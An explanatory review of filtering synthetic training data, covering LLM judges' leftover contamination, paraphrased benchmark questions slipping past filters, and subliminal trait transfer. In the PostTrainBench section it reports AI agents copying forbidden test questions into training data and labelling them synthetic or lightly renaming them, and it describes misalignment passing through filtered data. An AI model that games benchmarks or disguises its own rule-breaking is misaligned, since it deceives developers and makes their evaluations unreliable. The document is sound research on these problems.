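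odds after filtering = odds before filtering × (b ÷ g)

The example starts with odds of 1 bad candidate to 9 good ones. A judge that accepts 10% of bad examples (b) and 90% of good ones (g) divides those odds by nine, which gives 1 to 81, or about 1.2% contamination. The same judge leaves 10% contamination if half the candidates were bad, and about 0.1% if only 1% were. If a judge accepts good and bad examples at the same rate, contamination doesn't change, however many examples it rejects.

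When contamination is low, a leniency ratio multiplies it by roughly the same factor. But multiplying a tiny number by 20 can still give a small one. Suppose that a judge accepts 0.1% of other models' bad examples and 2% of its own. With the same 100,000 candidates, this ratio of 20 means 200 bad examples instead of 10, and 0.25% contamination. A judge that accepts 40% of other models' bad examples and 60% of its own has a ratio of only 1.5, but it leaves 6,000 bad examples instead of 4,000, and 6.9% contamination. (GPT-5's ratio of 20 on code was a different case, because it passed 38% of its own failures.)

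### Does a second pass help?

A second pass could reduce contamination a lot or not at all, depending on whether the judge repeats its mistakes from the first pass. The table continues the example with a false-pass rate of 10%.

| Rule | Bad kept | Good kept | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 1,000 | 81,000 | 1.2% |
| Two passes, same verdicts | 1,000 | 81,000 | 1.2% |
| Two passes, independent errors, both must accept | 100 | 72,900 | 0.14% |
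| Two passes, independent errors, both must reject to remove | 1,900 | 89,100 | 2.1% |

A judge that rereads an example with the same prompt is likely to repeat most of its verdicts. A different judge may repeat them too. In the customer-service study by Chang and colleagues, the second judge kept 16 of the 18 wrong labels that the first had missed. How much a second pass helps depends on its false-pass rate on the bad examples the first judge missed, which may be much higher than its rate on bad examples in general.

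Checks that use different information are more likely to make different mistakes. *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs* (2026) combined a language-model judge that read the source article with a rule-based grader that used reference data. People checked 112 records, and all 49 that both the judge and the grader had accepted were correct. This is encouraging, but finding no errors in 49 records is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. Also, a language model had extracted the records from articles rather than inventing them.

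The rule in the last row of the table is used in practice. *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) describes a filter that removes a question only if two judges agree that it gives away its answer. The filter applies the same rule to chains of tool calls whose middle steps don't affect the result. Requiring agreement protects good examples that one judge mistakenly rejects, but a bad example survives if either judge misses it.

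Retrying rejected examples can also let more bad ones through. Suppose the generator always gets a certain question wrong and the judge has an independent 10% chance of accepting each wrong answer. After five attempts, the chance that one has passed is 41%.

### What people found in filtered data

Several teams had people read examples that an automated filter had accepted. In *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, Liu, Wu and Fang (2026) checked questions paired with database queries. In *Dual Optimal*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked training examples for an assistant that flatters users less. *X-Coder* (2026) covers programming tasks with model-written solutions and tests, and *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) covers good answers paired with deliberately worsened versions. *RARE* (2026) used similar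 filtering, but its questions were for a benchmark rather than a training set.

| Work | Accepted examples checked | Share found bad |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 200 | 9.4%, after reweighting |
| Wang and colleagues | Number not given | 4.9% to 10.8% |
| *X-Coder* | 150 | 12.7% had a wrong solution |
| *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* | 100 | 8% |
| *RARE*, first filter | 120 | 6.7% |
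| *RARE*, second filter | 120 | 10.0% |

These rates are several times higher than the 1.2% in the worked example. To leave 8% contamination while keeping 90% of good examples, a filter would have to accept 70% of the bad ones if 10% of candidates were bad, or 18% if 30% were bad. An audit of accepted examples alone therefore can't show whether contamination comes from a poor judge or a poor generator.

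Residual contamination is the share of accepted examples that are bad, so rejected examples don't belong in the denominator. *RARE* reports that 4.2% of its 480 checked verdicts were false passes, but half of the 480 were rejections. The 20 false passes make up 8.3% of the 240 accepted examples.

The same sampling affects the catch rate. *RARE* reports that its first filter caught 89.6% of bad examples, but this figure comes from a sample with equal numbers of accepted and rejected examples. If the filter rejected 10% of candidates, the same error rates within each group would mean that it caught only 49% of the bad ones, because accepted examples would outnumber rejected ones nine to one.

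Wang and colleagues generated examples with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choosing one at random for each stage of generation. GPT-4.1-nano, a model related to GPT-5.1, checked the results, and four graduate students then reviewed them. Together, the two checks removed 8.8% of the examples. An audit of the rest found unrealistic scenarios in 2.4%, unfaithful answers in 3.5% and poor contrasting answers in 4.9%. Some examples may have had more than one fault, so between 4.9% and 10.8% of the remaining examples were bad. Even if every removed example was bad, the two checks caught only about two thirds of the bad examples at the lower figure and about half at the higher one.

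Those rates come from one human auditor. GLM-5-Turbo, which had no other role in the project, found more faults of every type, from 5.6% to 8.8%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model was too sensitive, but the human auditor may also have missed some faults. The audit doesn't separate examples by generator, so it can't show whether GPT-4.1-nano was more lenient toward GPT-5.1.

In *X-Coder*, 12.7% of tasks also had tests with wrong expected outputs, which the pipeline had chosen by vote. In 94% of these cases, the expected output was empty because the task didn't specify an input and output format. The team added a simple rule to reject such tasks, which is more reliable than another judge for a mechanical fault like this.

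Audits rarely show how much the filter improved the data, because that also requires labels from before filtering. *DKL* (2026) gives enough information for an estimate. Llama 3.1 70B rated question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 10, and the pipeline kept only those with a 10, the strictest possible cut-off. It discarded 31% of all pairs and about 71% of those that people had labelled ill-formed. If the labelled pairs were typical, the filter kept about 29% of ill-formed pairs and 69% of all pairs, so the ill-formed share fell to 0.29 ÷ 0.69, or about 42%, of its original level.

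Reading examples individually can also miss problems with the whole set, such as too much repetition. In *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, Jiao and Xiong (2026) built groups of examples with nearly identical average scores for individual usefulness, but the groups had quite different effects on the models trained on them. The leftover formula doesn't capture this kind of defect.

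### A strict judge can be a poor filter

The database project by Liu and colleagues shows why a low false-pass rate isn't enough. GPT-5.4 wrote the questions, and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote a query to answer them. The pipeline accepted a query if at least two models' queries returned the same results, and sent the remaining disagreements to a debate stage. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each query faithfully answered its question. The 9.4% in the earlier table is for the question-query pairs before this judge removed any.

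Analysts noticed that GPT-4o-mini was rejecting good queries, so two of the researchers labelled 234 pairs, mostly ones it had flagged. They found that 192 were good and 42 were bad. The table applies the leftover formula to this set. The figures for bad pairs kept by Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.6-27B are calculated from other scores in the paper.

| Judge | Good kept | Bad kept | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
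| No judge | 100% | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini, original prompt | 23% | 14% | 12% |
| GPT-4o-mini, without query results | 93% | 60% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 95% | 36% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98% | 36% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 96% | About 30% | About 6% |

With its original prompt, GPT-4o-mini had the lowest false-pass rate but left more contamination than any of the other three models, because it also rejected 77% of the good pairs. Its most common mistake was to treat only customer codes A to D as valid and reject queries whose results included others, such as "E" and "z". When Liu and colleagues removed the results from the prompt, the model's agreement with people rose from a kappa of 0.04 to 0.37. But contamination stayed at 12%, because the model kept more bad pairs as well as more good ones.

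This set contains unusually difficult cases. In the sample of 200 pairs, Qwen3.6-27B disagreed with people on only 4, so removing the pairs it flagged would leave at most 4 bad ones. The agreement scores imply that between a sixth and a fifth of the 200 pairs were bad, which is higher than the 9.4% and hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the sample as uniformly random. The 9.4% therefore depends on how the researchers reweighted the results.

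They recommend using three strong judges, accepting a verdict only when all three agree and sending the other cases to people. On the 234 pairs, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.6-27B agreed on about 210. The published scores imply that the unanimous verdict was wrong for about 10 of those, but they don't show how many of the 10 were bad examples that passed.

GPT-4o-mini was far too strict, even though its developer also made the model that wrote the questions and one of the three that wrote the queries. Claude Opus 4.7 also had a model from its own family among the query writers, while Qwen3.6-27B was unrelated to all of them, and the two performed about equally well. Any effect of family was too small to distinguish from the effects of ability and prompting.

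### Planted faults in an all-Qwen pipeline

Bhattacharjee and colleagues planted some faults in their all-Qwen experiment, so they could measure leftover faults without human labels. Their pipeline attaches a provenance record to each example, identifying the exact passage the generator used, and one filter checks the example against that passage. The other filter scores general quality without using the source.

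The paper's low catch rate for instruction faults would make sense if it covered only the source check, and figures from the repair experiment support that reading. For the 8B generator and the 14B judge, the paper lists 89.3% of planted faults and 29.3% of other examples as rejected, but it also reports that 88.5% of all examples passed after repair, so these figures can't all describe the final data.

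If planted faults make up 20% of the examples, the first two figures imply that the filters rejected 41% of all examples. That is close to the 42% they rejected before any repair, and the 4B figures also match. The higher catch rates therefore probably describe the first pass through both filters, and the lower ones the source check alone. The table assumes this, and also that the four types of fault were equally common.

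| Generator | Caught by source check | Contamination | Caught by both filters | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 22% | 19% | 67% | 11% |
| Qwen3 4B | 62% | 10% | 81% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 74% | 7% | 89% | 4% |

All three sets began with about 20% contamination from planted faults. For the smallest generator, the source check barely reduced it, because the check rejected other examples almost as often as planted faults. A larger judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, caught 69% of this generator's planted faults, slightly more than the 14B judge, but kept only 42% of all examples instead of 58%. On the same reading, contamination would be 15%, higher than with the smaller judge.

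These figures leave out ordinary mistakes in the other 80% of examples. They also don't apply to the data after repair, since a rewritten example may no longer contain its planted fault.

A separate test used FaithDial, a set of 3,507 dialogue replies labelled as faithful or unfaithful to their source. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe recall as the share of faithful replies that pass. On that reading, precision is the share of passing replies that are faithful, so 41% of the replies that passed the source check with the largest judge were unfaithful. The rate was 43% when the judge had to search for the passage, and 73% when it scored quality without a source. At least 70% of all the replies must have been unfaithful before filtering, so the quality score was useless for removing them.

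The paper says the benefit of provenance holds "across judge families", but the three judges in that comparison are Qwen models of different sizes. Its limitations section correctly says that other families still need testing. Without an unrelated judge, the experiment can't show how much of the leftover contamination comes from leniency toward Qwen's own output.

### Checking one judge against another

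Comparing a judge's verdicts with those of a second model requires no human labels. In *From Procedures to Permissions*, GLM-5.2 both wrote and judged the agent logs, and GPT-6 Sol, a model from an unrelated family, agreed with it on 91 of 100 verdicts.

Agreement between two judges does not measure how many bad logs they both accept. If both models accepted the same 61 of the 100 logs and rejected the same 30, their agreement rate would be 91% whether 1 or 16 of the 61 accepted logs were bad.

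The 9 disagreements provide some evidence about favouritism. If GLM-5.2 was more lenient toward its own logs than GPT-6 Sol was, most of the disagreements should be logs that GLM-5.2 accepted and GPT-6 Sol rejected, but *From Procedures to Permissions* doesn't give this breakdown. GLM-5.2 accepted 65% of all logs, so it would have accepted about 65 in the sample, and GPT-6 Sol would have rejected at most 9 of those. This limits how much extra leniency the swap could have found in the sample, but not how many bad logs both models accepted.

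*HSS-Synth* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that produced about 230,000 training examples for the humanities and social sciences. Qwen3-30B-A3B performed every step. It selected and cleaned web documents and, for each one, wrote an instruction that the document could answer, checked that the two matched, and then wrote the final answer with the document in view. The paper also compares the pipeline's judge with both people and another model.

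Twenty people rated more than 400 of the source texts on the same quality scale as Qwen3-30B-A3B. The model's rating matched the human majority's for 86% of the texts and GPT-4.1's for 91%. If both percentages cover the same texts, Qwen differed from the human majority on 14% and from GPT-4.1 on 9%, so the two models must have agreed with each other but not with the human majority on at least 5%. Checking Qwen's ratings only by swapping in GPT-4.1 as the judge would have counted those texts as successes.

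Neither figure measures contamination in the finished dataset. People rated the web documents that the pipeline started from. Qwen hadn't written those documents, so its ratings of them couldn't show self-preference. The check comparing instructions with documents also came before the model wrote the final answers. Peng and colleagues show that their quality scale is reasonably reliable, but a new mistake in a final answer would not have affected any of these results.

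### Does a related judge leave more contamination?

No published study appears to isolate a judge's leniency toward its own model family when it filters training data. Experiments on self-preference measure the judge's verdicts but don't examine a dataset built from the examples it accepts. Audits of filtered datasets don't compare related and unrelated judges on the same generator's output.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) looked for a related effect in evaluation, using Qwen3-8B and Granite-4.1-8B trained as dental-hygiene coaches on data that included text by Claude. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored the trained models' answers. If Claude Sonnet 5.5 favoured models that had learned from Claude's text, its scores should have risen relative to GPT-6.1 Sol's as the training set grew. No measure showed this rise in both trained models. This is evidence against one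 form of favouritism, but their answers may resemble Claude's writing less than Claude's own output does.

A direct test would use examples from one generator, reliably labelled as good or bad. Researchers would filter the same examples with the generator itself, a sibling model and an unrelated model of similar ability. They would then compare the contamination left by each judge when all three keep the same share of good examples. If they kept different shares, a difference in general strictness could look like favouritism.

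Until someone runs such a test, the formula can only roughly estimate the effect. In the rubric study by Pombal and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 29.7% of its own code failures and 16.6% of unrelated models' failures. If 10% of candidates are bad and the judge keeps 90% of the good ones, bad examples would make up 3.5% of what it keeps from its own output and 2.0% of what it keeps from unrelated models. Some of that difference may arise because its own mistakes are harder to spot, rather than because it is lenient toward itself.

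## Do rephrased test questions survive filtering?

Most rephrased test questions get past the filters that developers commonly use, because those filters look for shared wording.

A generator can produce a rephrased test question without being asked to. Benchmarks are on the public web, so the generator was probably trained on many of them. When a developer asks it for thousands of school maths problems, some may be memorised problems with different names and phrasing. Sometimes even the wording stays the same. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) describes a synthetic corpus of 159.6 million science and maths documents, in which a few questions from GSM8K (school maths) and MMLU (general knowledge) appeared word for word. A word-matching tool found only 17 contaminated documents, but it couldn't have found rephrased questions.

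Some pipelines also rephrase text on purpose. *MiST* (Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues, 2026), which presents a pair of cybersecurity models, used Qwen3-30B-A3B to reword source documents while keeping their technical meaning. If a source document contains a test question, this step can produce a copy of the question that word matching misses. Translation has the same effect. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) used Gemma-4-31B-it to translate English documents, including maths and question-and-answer text, into Indian languages and then score its own translations. A faithful translation of a test question should get a high score.

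These copies matter because a benchmark score is supposed to predict how well the student will do on new questions. Suppose a student can solve 60% of new questions, and the benchmark has 1,000 questions. If the student has trained on reworded versions of 200 of them and now gets all 200 right, its score rises to 68%, although it is no better at other questions.

### Three filters on one question

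Here are an invented test question, a paraphrase and a similar problem with different numbers:

| Version | Text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Test question | A baker sells 12 loaves in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon. Each loaf costs 3 dollars. How much money does the baker earn that day? | $108 |
| Paraphrase | Before noon a bakery sold a dozen loaves at 3 dollars apiece, and after lunch it sold double that number. What were its takings for the day? | $108 |
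| New numbers | A baker sells 15 loaves in the morning and three times as many in the afternoon. Each loaf costs 4 dollars. How much money does the baker earn that day? | $240 |

A word-overlap filter removes any training example that shares a run of, say, 13 consecutive words with the test question. The paraphrase passes because the longest run it shares is two words, "3 dollars". The version with new numbers also passes, since its longest shared run is ten words, from "dollars" to "day".

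Searching for shorter runs catches more. *K2-Horizon* (2026) searched for runs of 8, which would match the version with new numbers but still not the paraphrase. The paper acknowledges that its filter can't find paraphrased or translated questions. The filter removed 197,149 matches, and about 87% were near-exact copies. Since the filter can't detect paraphrases, that high share doesn't mean they are rare.

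The second kind of filter uses embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings, a and b, is

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Here a · b means multiplying the lists number by number and adding the results. The short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. Identical texts score 1, and developers remove any example that scores above a cut-off. The paraphrase should score fairly high because it is also about a bakery's daily sales. But the version with new numbers may score even higher, so a cut-off low enough to catch the paraphrase would probably also remove that version, along with other bakery problems that need different arithmetic.

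The third option is to show a language model both texts and ask whether they are the same problem. The model can recognize that "a dozen" means 12 and that the two questions require the same calculation. Whether it flags the version with new numbers depends on how the developer defines "the same". Comparing a million training examples with 1,000 test questions would take a billion checks, so developers first use word overlap or embeddings to select likely pairs, and the model doesn't check any paraphrase that this step misses.

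### How the filters compare on real training data

In *What Should We Remove?*, Xin (2026) compared these filters on 16 public collections of maths training problems, with about 1.67 million items in total. Two reviewers labelled 594 pairs of training and test problems without seeing the filters' decisions. The table shows results for three collections that Xin held out for a final test. Recall is the share of true copies that a filter caught, and precision is the share of flagged pairs that were true copies. The embedding filters, which used Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, also removed everything that the word-overlap filter flagged.

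| Filter | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 7% | 100% |
| Word overlap | 30% | 70% |
| Embeddings, cut-off 0.95 | 63% | 82% |
| Embeddings, cut-off 0.90 | 88% | 67% |
| Embeddings, cut-off 0.80 | 99% | 16% |
| Pipeline with a language-model judge | 98% | 98% |

No embedding cut-off did well on both measures. On the other collections, no cut-off had precision above 22%, while the pipeline with the judge reached 95%. The loosest cut-off would remove 16,067 items from the full set, and the pipeline with the judge would remove 1,314. The reviewers checked 59 items that the loosest cut-off had removed and found that 52 were different problems, wrongly flagged.

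The judge's 98% recall covers only pairs that an earlier search had selected, so a paraphrase that the search missed doesn't count as an error. Xin also treats a problem with new numbers and a new answer as a different problem, so removing it counts as a mistake.

### Planted copies

Researchers can avoid the first of those problems by planting the contamination themselves. *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity* (Mehta, 2026) did this with 450 questions from MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval (short Python tasks). One set of synthetic data contained exact test questions, another had paraphrases by GPT-4, a third had related problems on the same topics, and a fourth had examples that imitated the benchmarks' style of reasoning.

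Mehta reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Filter | Exact copies | Paraphrases | Related problems | Similar reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13-word overlap | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.49 | Not reported |
| Embeddings, then GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.55 | Not reported |
| Mehta's hierarchical method | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

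The hierarchical method combines four signals: how predictable the test questions are to the trained model, whether synthetic examples cluster near test questions in embedding space, whether their reasoning steps match, and whether the model's accuracy drops when the test questions are reworded. The first and last signals require a model that has already trained on the data, so the full method partly tests the student model rather than filtering its data.

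F1 scores depend on false alarms as well as the detection rate, although Mehta interprets one of them as a detection rate. An F1 of 0.40 means that word overlap caught at least a quarter of the paraphrases, and exactly a quarter if it raised no false alarms. This suggests that GPT-4 often left long runs of the original wording unchanged, so paraphrases from a generator that rewrites more freely would be harder to catch. Embedding similarity should catch every exact copy, and if it did, its F1 of 0.52 means that only about 35% of the examples it flagged were contaminated.

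The paper's claim of a 26.5% average improvement doesn't match its main results, where the new method beats the best alternative by about 20 points on related problems and 10 points on average. Whether a related problem on the same topic counts as contamination is also debatable, and by Xin's definition it usually doesn't.

### How common are duplicates in meaning?

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) use a broader definition in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They call a training example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question, however different the wording, and they call training on such examples soft contamination. The bakery problem with new numbers would probably count as a semantic duplicate.

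The researchers searched 1% of the text from Olmo 3's first training stage and all the data from later stages. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers publish its training data. For each test question, the researchers used embeddings to find the closest 0.1% of training examples. Gemini 3 Flash then checked up to 100 of these from each of five datasets, and Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the pairs Flash flagged.

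Every question in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and 76% of the competition problems from CodeForces had at least one semantic duplicate. The researchers ran the filters that several developers have described in their model reports, plus some standard alternatives. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

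Duplicates can occur without anyone copying the benchmarks. One MBPP task is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate is another function that does the same. Programmers write such functions all the time, so a large collection of code would contain duplicates even if none of its contributors had seen MBPP. These figures therefore show how many equivalent tasks get through the filter, but not how many came from a generator repeating a test question.

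The counts may still be too low. On 190 hand-labelled pairs, Gemini 3 Flash caught at least 96% of the equivalent tasks but missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs and 17% of the MBPP pairs in which one task was only part of the other. Olmo 3's data also contains relatively little deliberately rephrased text, which many newer pipelines produce in bulk.

Exact copies also got through filtering. At least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. The Olmo team has since fixed this.

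### How much do scores rise?

Spiesberger and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 7B on copies of half the questions in each of three benchmarks and tested it on both halves. The third benchmark, MuSR, tests reasoning about long stories. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions. The ranges cover different ways of rewording the questions.

| | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 66.0% | 36.9% | 46.4% |
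| Exact copies, copied half | 87.9% | 48.4% | 63.0% |
| Exact copies, other half | 87.3% | 43.4% | 48.8% |
| Semantic duplicates, copied half | 85.7–87.5% | 28.0–39.2% | 55.1% |
| Semantic duplicates, other half | 86.0–87.9% | 28.4–36.8% | 53.6% |

Training on reworded MuSR questions raised the model's score by about 20 points, as much as training on exact copies did. The gain was just as large on MuSR questions the model had never seen in any form. Training on similar texts that weren't duplicates barely changed the score. The model got no better at a different set of detective stories, but it scored close to chance on those throughout, so they were a poor test of whether its reasoning had improved. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, because the model improves at the benchmark but not at related tasks.

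The other benchmarks don't fit the pattern as well. Semantic duplicates hardly helped on ZebraLogic, and one way of rewording the puzzles lowered the score by more than 8 points. The duplicates helped on MBPP, but the model's score on HumanEval also rose, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so some of the MBPP gain seems to be real programming skill, which a developer would want to keep.

A final experiment used a more realistic level of contamination. The researchers estimated from MBPP that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test question. They trained three base models on 10,000 examples, including four reworded versions of each of 125 MuSR questions. After ten passes through the data, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 questions than models trained on clean data.

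That result is less realistic than it sounds. The rate came from common coding tasks, and the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo 3 data they searched. They also duplicated 125 questions at once, which contaminated 5% of the training set. Olmo 3 showed no gain after five passes, and part of the later gap appeared because the clean model got worse. The two Qwen models showed clear gains by the fifth pass, which makes the effect fairly convincing.

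### Test questions labelled as synthetic data

AI agents can also put copies of test questions into training data. In *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), agents had ten hours on one GPU to train a small model to do well on a particular benchmark. They could find or write their own training data, but the rules prohibited using the test questions. An auditing model reported 23 cases of contamination by five agents, including 12 by Claude Opus 4.6 in 84 runs.

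Some agents wrote test questions directly into their scripts and presented them as synthetic examples. In a code comment, Kimi K2.5 called one such set synthetic and "exactly like HumanEval format". Claude Opus 4.6 added "_custom" to the names of some functions but left their descriptions, logic and tests unchanged. A word-overlap filter would probably catch these copies because most of the text is the same.

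Other cases would be harder to catch. Claude Opus 4.6 looked up which questions its model had failed on BFCL, a test of calling software functions, and wrote new training examples aimed at those failures. Kimi K2.5 read the evaluation files for HealthBench and wrote data to match their topics and grading criteria. Such examples may not restate any one test question, so a model that compares each example with one test question at a time could reasonably accept them all.

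The auditor, an agent running GPT-5.1 Codex, could read the code from each run, which a filter that receives only the finished examples cannot do. It could see which datasets a script loaded and any comments about them. In one comment, Claude Opus 4.6 listed by number the test questions it had copied. The auditor's instructions were to count any use of the test data as a violation, including reuse of the questions with new answers, and to count unclear cases as well. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that their auditor may have missed some cases and wrongly flagged others.

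### Would a related judge miss more copies?

No published study appears to test whether a judge from the generator's own family misses more reworded test questions than an unrelated judge does. Ovadia and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B both to write and to check their synthetic data. They warn that a judge from the same family may share the generator's blind spots and that their 13-word filter can't rule out paraphrased test questions, but they don't measure either effect. Before generating any data, they removed source records that appeared in some of the benchmarks, a precaution that works however the generator words its output.

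Two of the other studies also used related models. In Mehta's experiment, GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases and also judged them in one of the filters, but no other model judged the same pairs with the same method. In *PostTrainBench*, GPT-5.1 Codex audited several agents that ran on OpenAI models. It reported only one substantive case for GPT-5.3 Codex, but none at all for the unrelated Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without a second auditor from another developer, readers can't tell from these counts whether the auditor was lenient or the agents behaved differently.

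Self-preference may matter less in detecting rephrased test questions than in quality filtering. The judge only has to decide whether two texts pose the same problem, so preferring the style of one gives it little reason to call them different. Shared blind spots could still matter if recognising the match takes insight, as when a test question is a special case of a more general problem. Researchers could test this by having several models paraphrase the same test questions, then comparing how many of each model's paraphrases are missed by that model, a sibling model and an unrelated one.

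## Can a trait pass to a new model when every example looks clean?

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from the model that generated its training data, even though the data is unrelated to that trait. The effect is strongest when both models start from the same parameters. Much of the evidence comes from small models and harmless traits, such as a favourite animal.

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported and named the effect in 2025, and *Nature* later published the work as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes Cloud and colleagues' best-known experiment. Cloud's team gave a generator a system prompt (standing instructions that come before a conversation) saying that it loved owls, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred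 to the trait and trained a student on the rest. The student chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline did.

When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers among all the responses, the effect shrank sharply, so it depended mainly on how the generator had arranged them. The effect also largely disappeared when the student came from a different base model than the generator. Harmful traits could pass to the student as well. A generator trained to behave badly in many situations produced a misaligned student, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

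### Why the starting model matters

An invented model has only two adjustable values, a and b, which both start at 0. The numbers it writes depend on a + b, while its preference for owls depends on a alone. Raising a to 1 gives the model a strong preference for owls, but it also raises a + b to 1, which slightly changes the numbers the model writes.

A student that starts from the same model learns to copy those numbers. Training only requires a + b to reach 1, and it raises both values equally, so each ends at 0.5. The student's liking for owls rises from 0 to 0.5, although the student never saw the word "owl". In a student that starts from another model, the numbers also depend on a + b, but the liking for owls depends on a − b. This student learns the same numbers just as well, and its liking for owls stays at 0.

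The general argument is similar. Suppose that the student has parameters θ and the generator has θ + Δ. If the difference is small, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where J records how much each output changes with each parameter. A small training step of size η that makes the student's outputs more like the generator's changes the student's parameters by

step = η JᵀJΔ

The overlap between this step and the generator's own change is

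Δ · step = η‖JΔ‖²

A square can't be negative, so the step never takes the student away from the generator, whatever the text is about. If the student starts from another model, its J is different, so the expression is no longer a square and the overlap can be positive, negative or zero. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that proves the same-model result for a single, sufficiently small step. Real training takes many steps on sampled text, and a student can move closer to the generator's parameters without acquiring a particular trait, so the theorem doesn't predict how strong the effect will be.

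A system prompt changes no parameters, so the owl experiment needs a slightly different explanation. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns to produce a similar vector. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Think are variants of one model, and a vector taken from either helped predict the numbers the other wrote when given the same trait, but vectors from a different model family didn't help.

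Starting from the same parameters therefore matters more here than belonging to the same family. Two variants trained from one base model share most of their training history, but models of different sizes in the same family, such as Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 3 4B, can't have started from the same parameters.

### Can traits pass between different models?

Some traits pass between different models, but usually much more weakly. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small students on number sequences from generators that favoured a particular animal. They compared these students with controls trained on numbers from generators without the preference. The table shows how many students named the animal with a higher probability than every control, and the typical gain among those students.

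| Generator and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting parameters and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
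| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The results in every row are statistically significant, so transfer doesn't strictly require a shared starting point. But the medians exclude students that failed to beat the controls, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) compares a Qwen student and a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct student more directly. Both trained on the same million number sequences, written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when prompted to love cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from 0 of 1,000 before training. The paper ran each setting only once, but smaller repeats showed the same gap.

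*Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill, letter counting, as the trait. A copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that was better at counting letters wrote the training data, and another copy trained on that data gained 16.8 points in letter-counting accuracy. A Nemotron student scored 9.5%, while its control scored 9.3%. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training on letter counting raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

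### Paraphrases of harmless sentences

Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary prose, a more typical kind of training data than number sequences, using GPT-4.1 nano as both generator and student. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,000 sentences on subjects unrelated to animals, such as how microscopes work. The researchers then prompted the generator to love a certain animal and to paraphrase each sentence without changing its meaning, so that only the wording could carry the preference.

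GPT-4o-mini scored each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less. They also removed paraphrases containing words associated with the animal. GPT-5-mini then rescored samples from the conditions with the strongest transfer and rejected only about 2% of the paraphrases that GPT-4o-mini had accepted. This filter was strict compared with those described earlier.

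The student trained on 10,000 of the remaining examples and then answered 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each. A control student trained on paraphrases written by a generator with no system prompt. The table shows how much more often the first student named the animal than the control did.

| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences hostile to the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
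| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |
| Owl | +3.6 points (not significant) | Not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 points | Not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 points | Not tested |

The last column comes from a second experiment, in which the dolphin-loving generator paraphrased sentences that called dolphins ugly or vicious. The student still came to prefer dolphins. The control student, which was trained on equally hostile paraphrases, named dolphins 34.4% of the time, close to the untrained model's 31.8%. Frequent mentions of dolphins therefore don't explain the student's preference.

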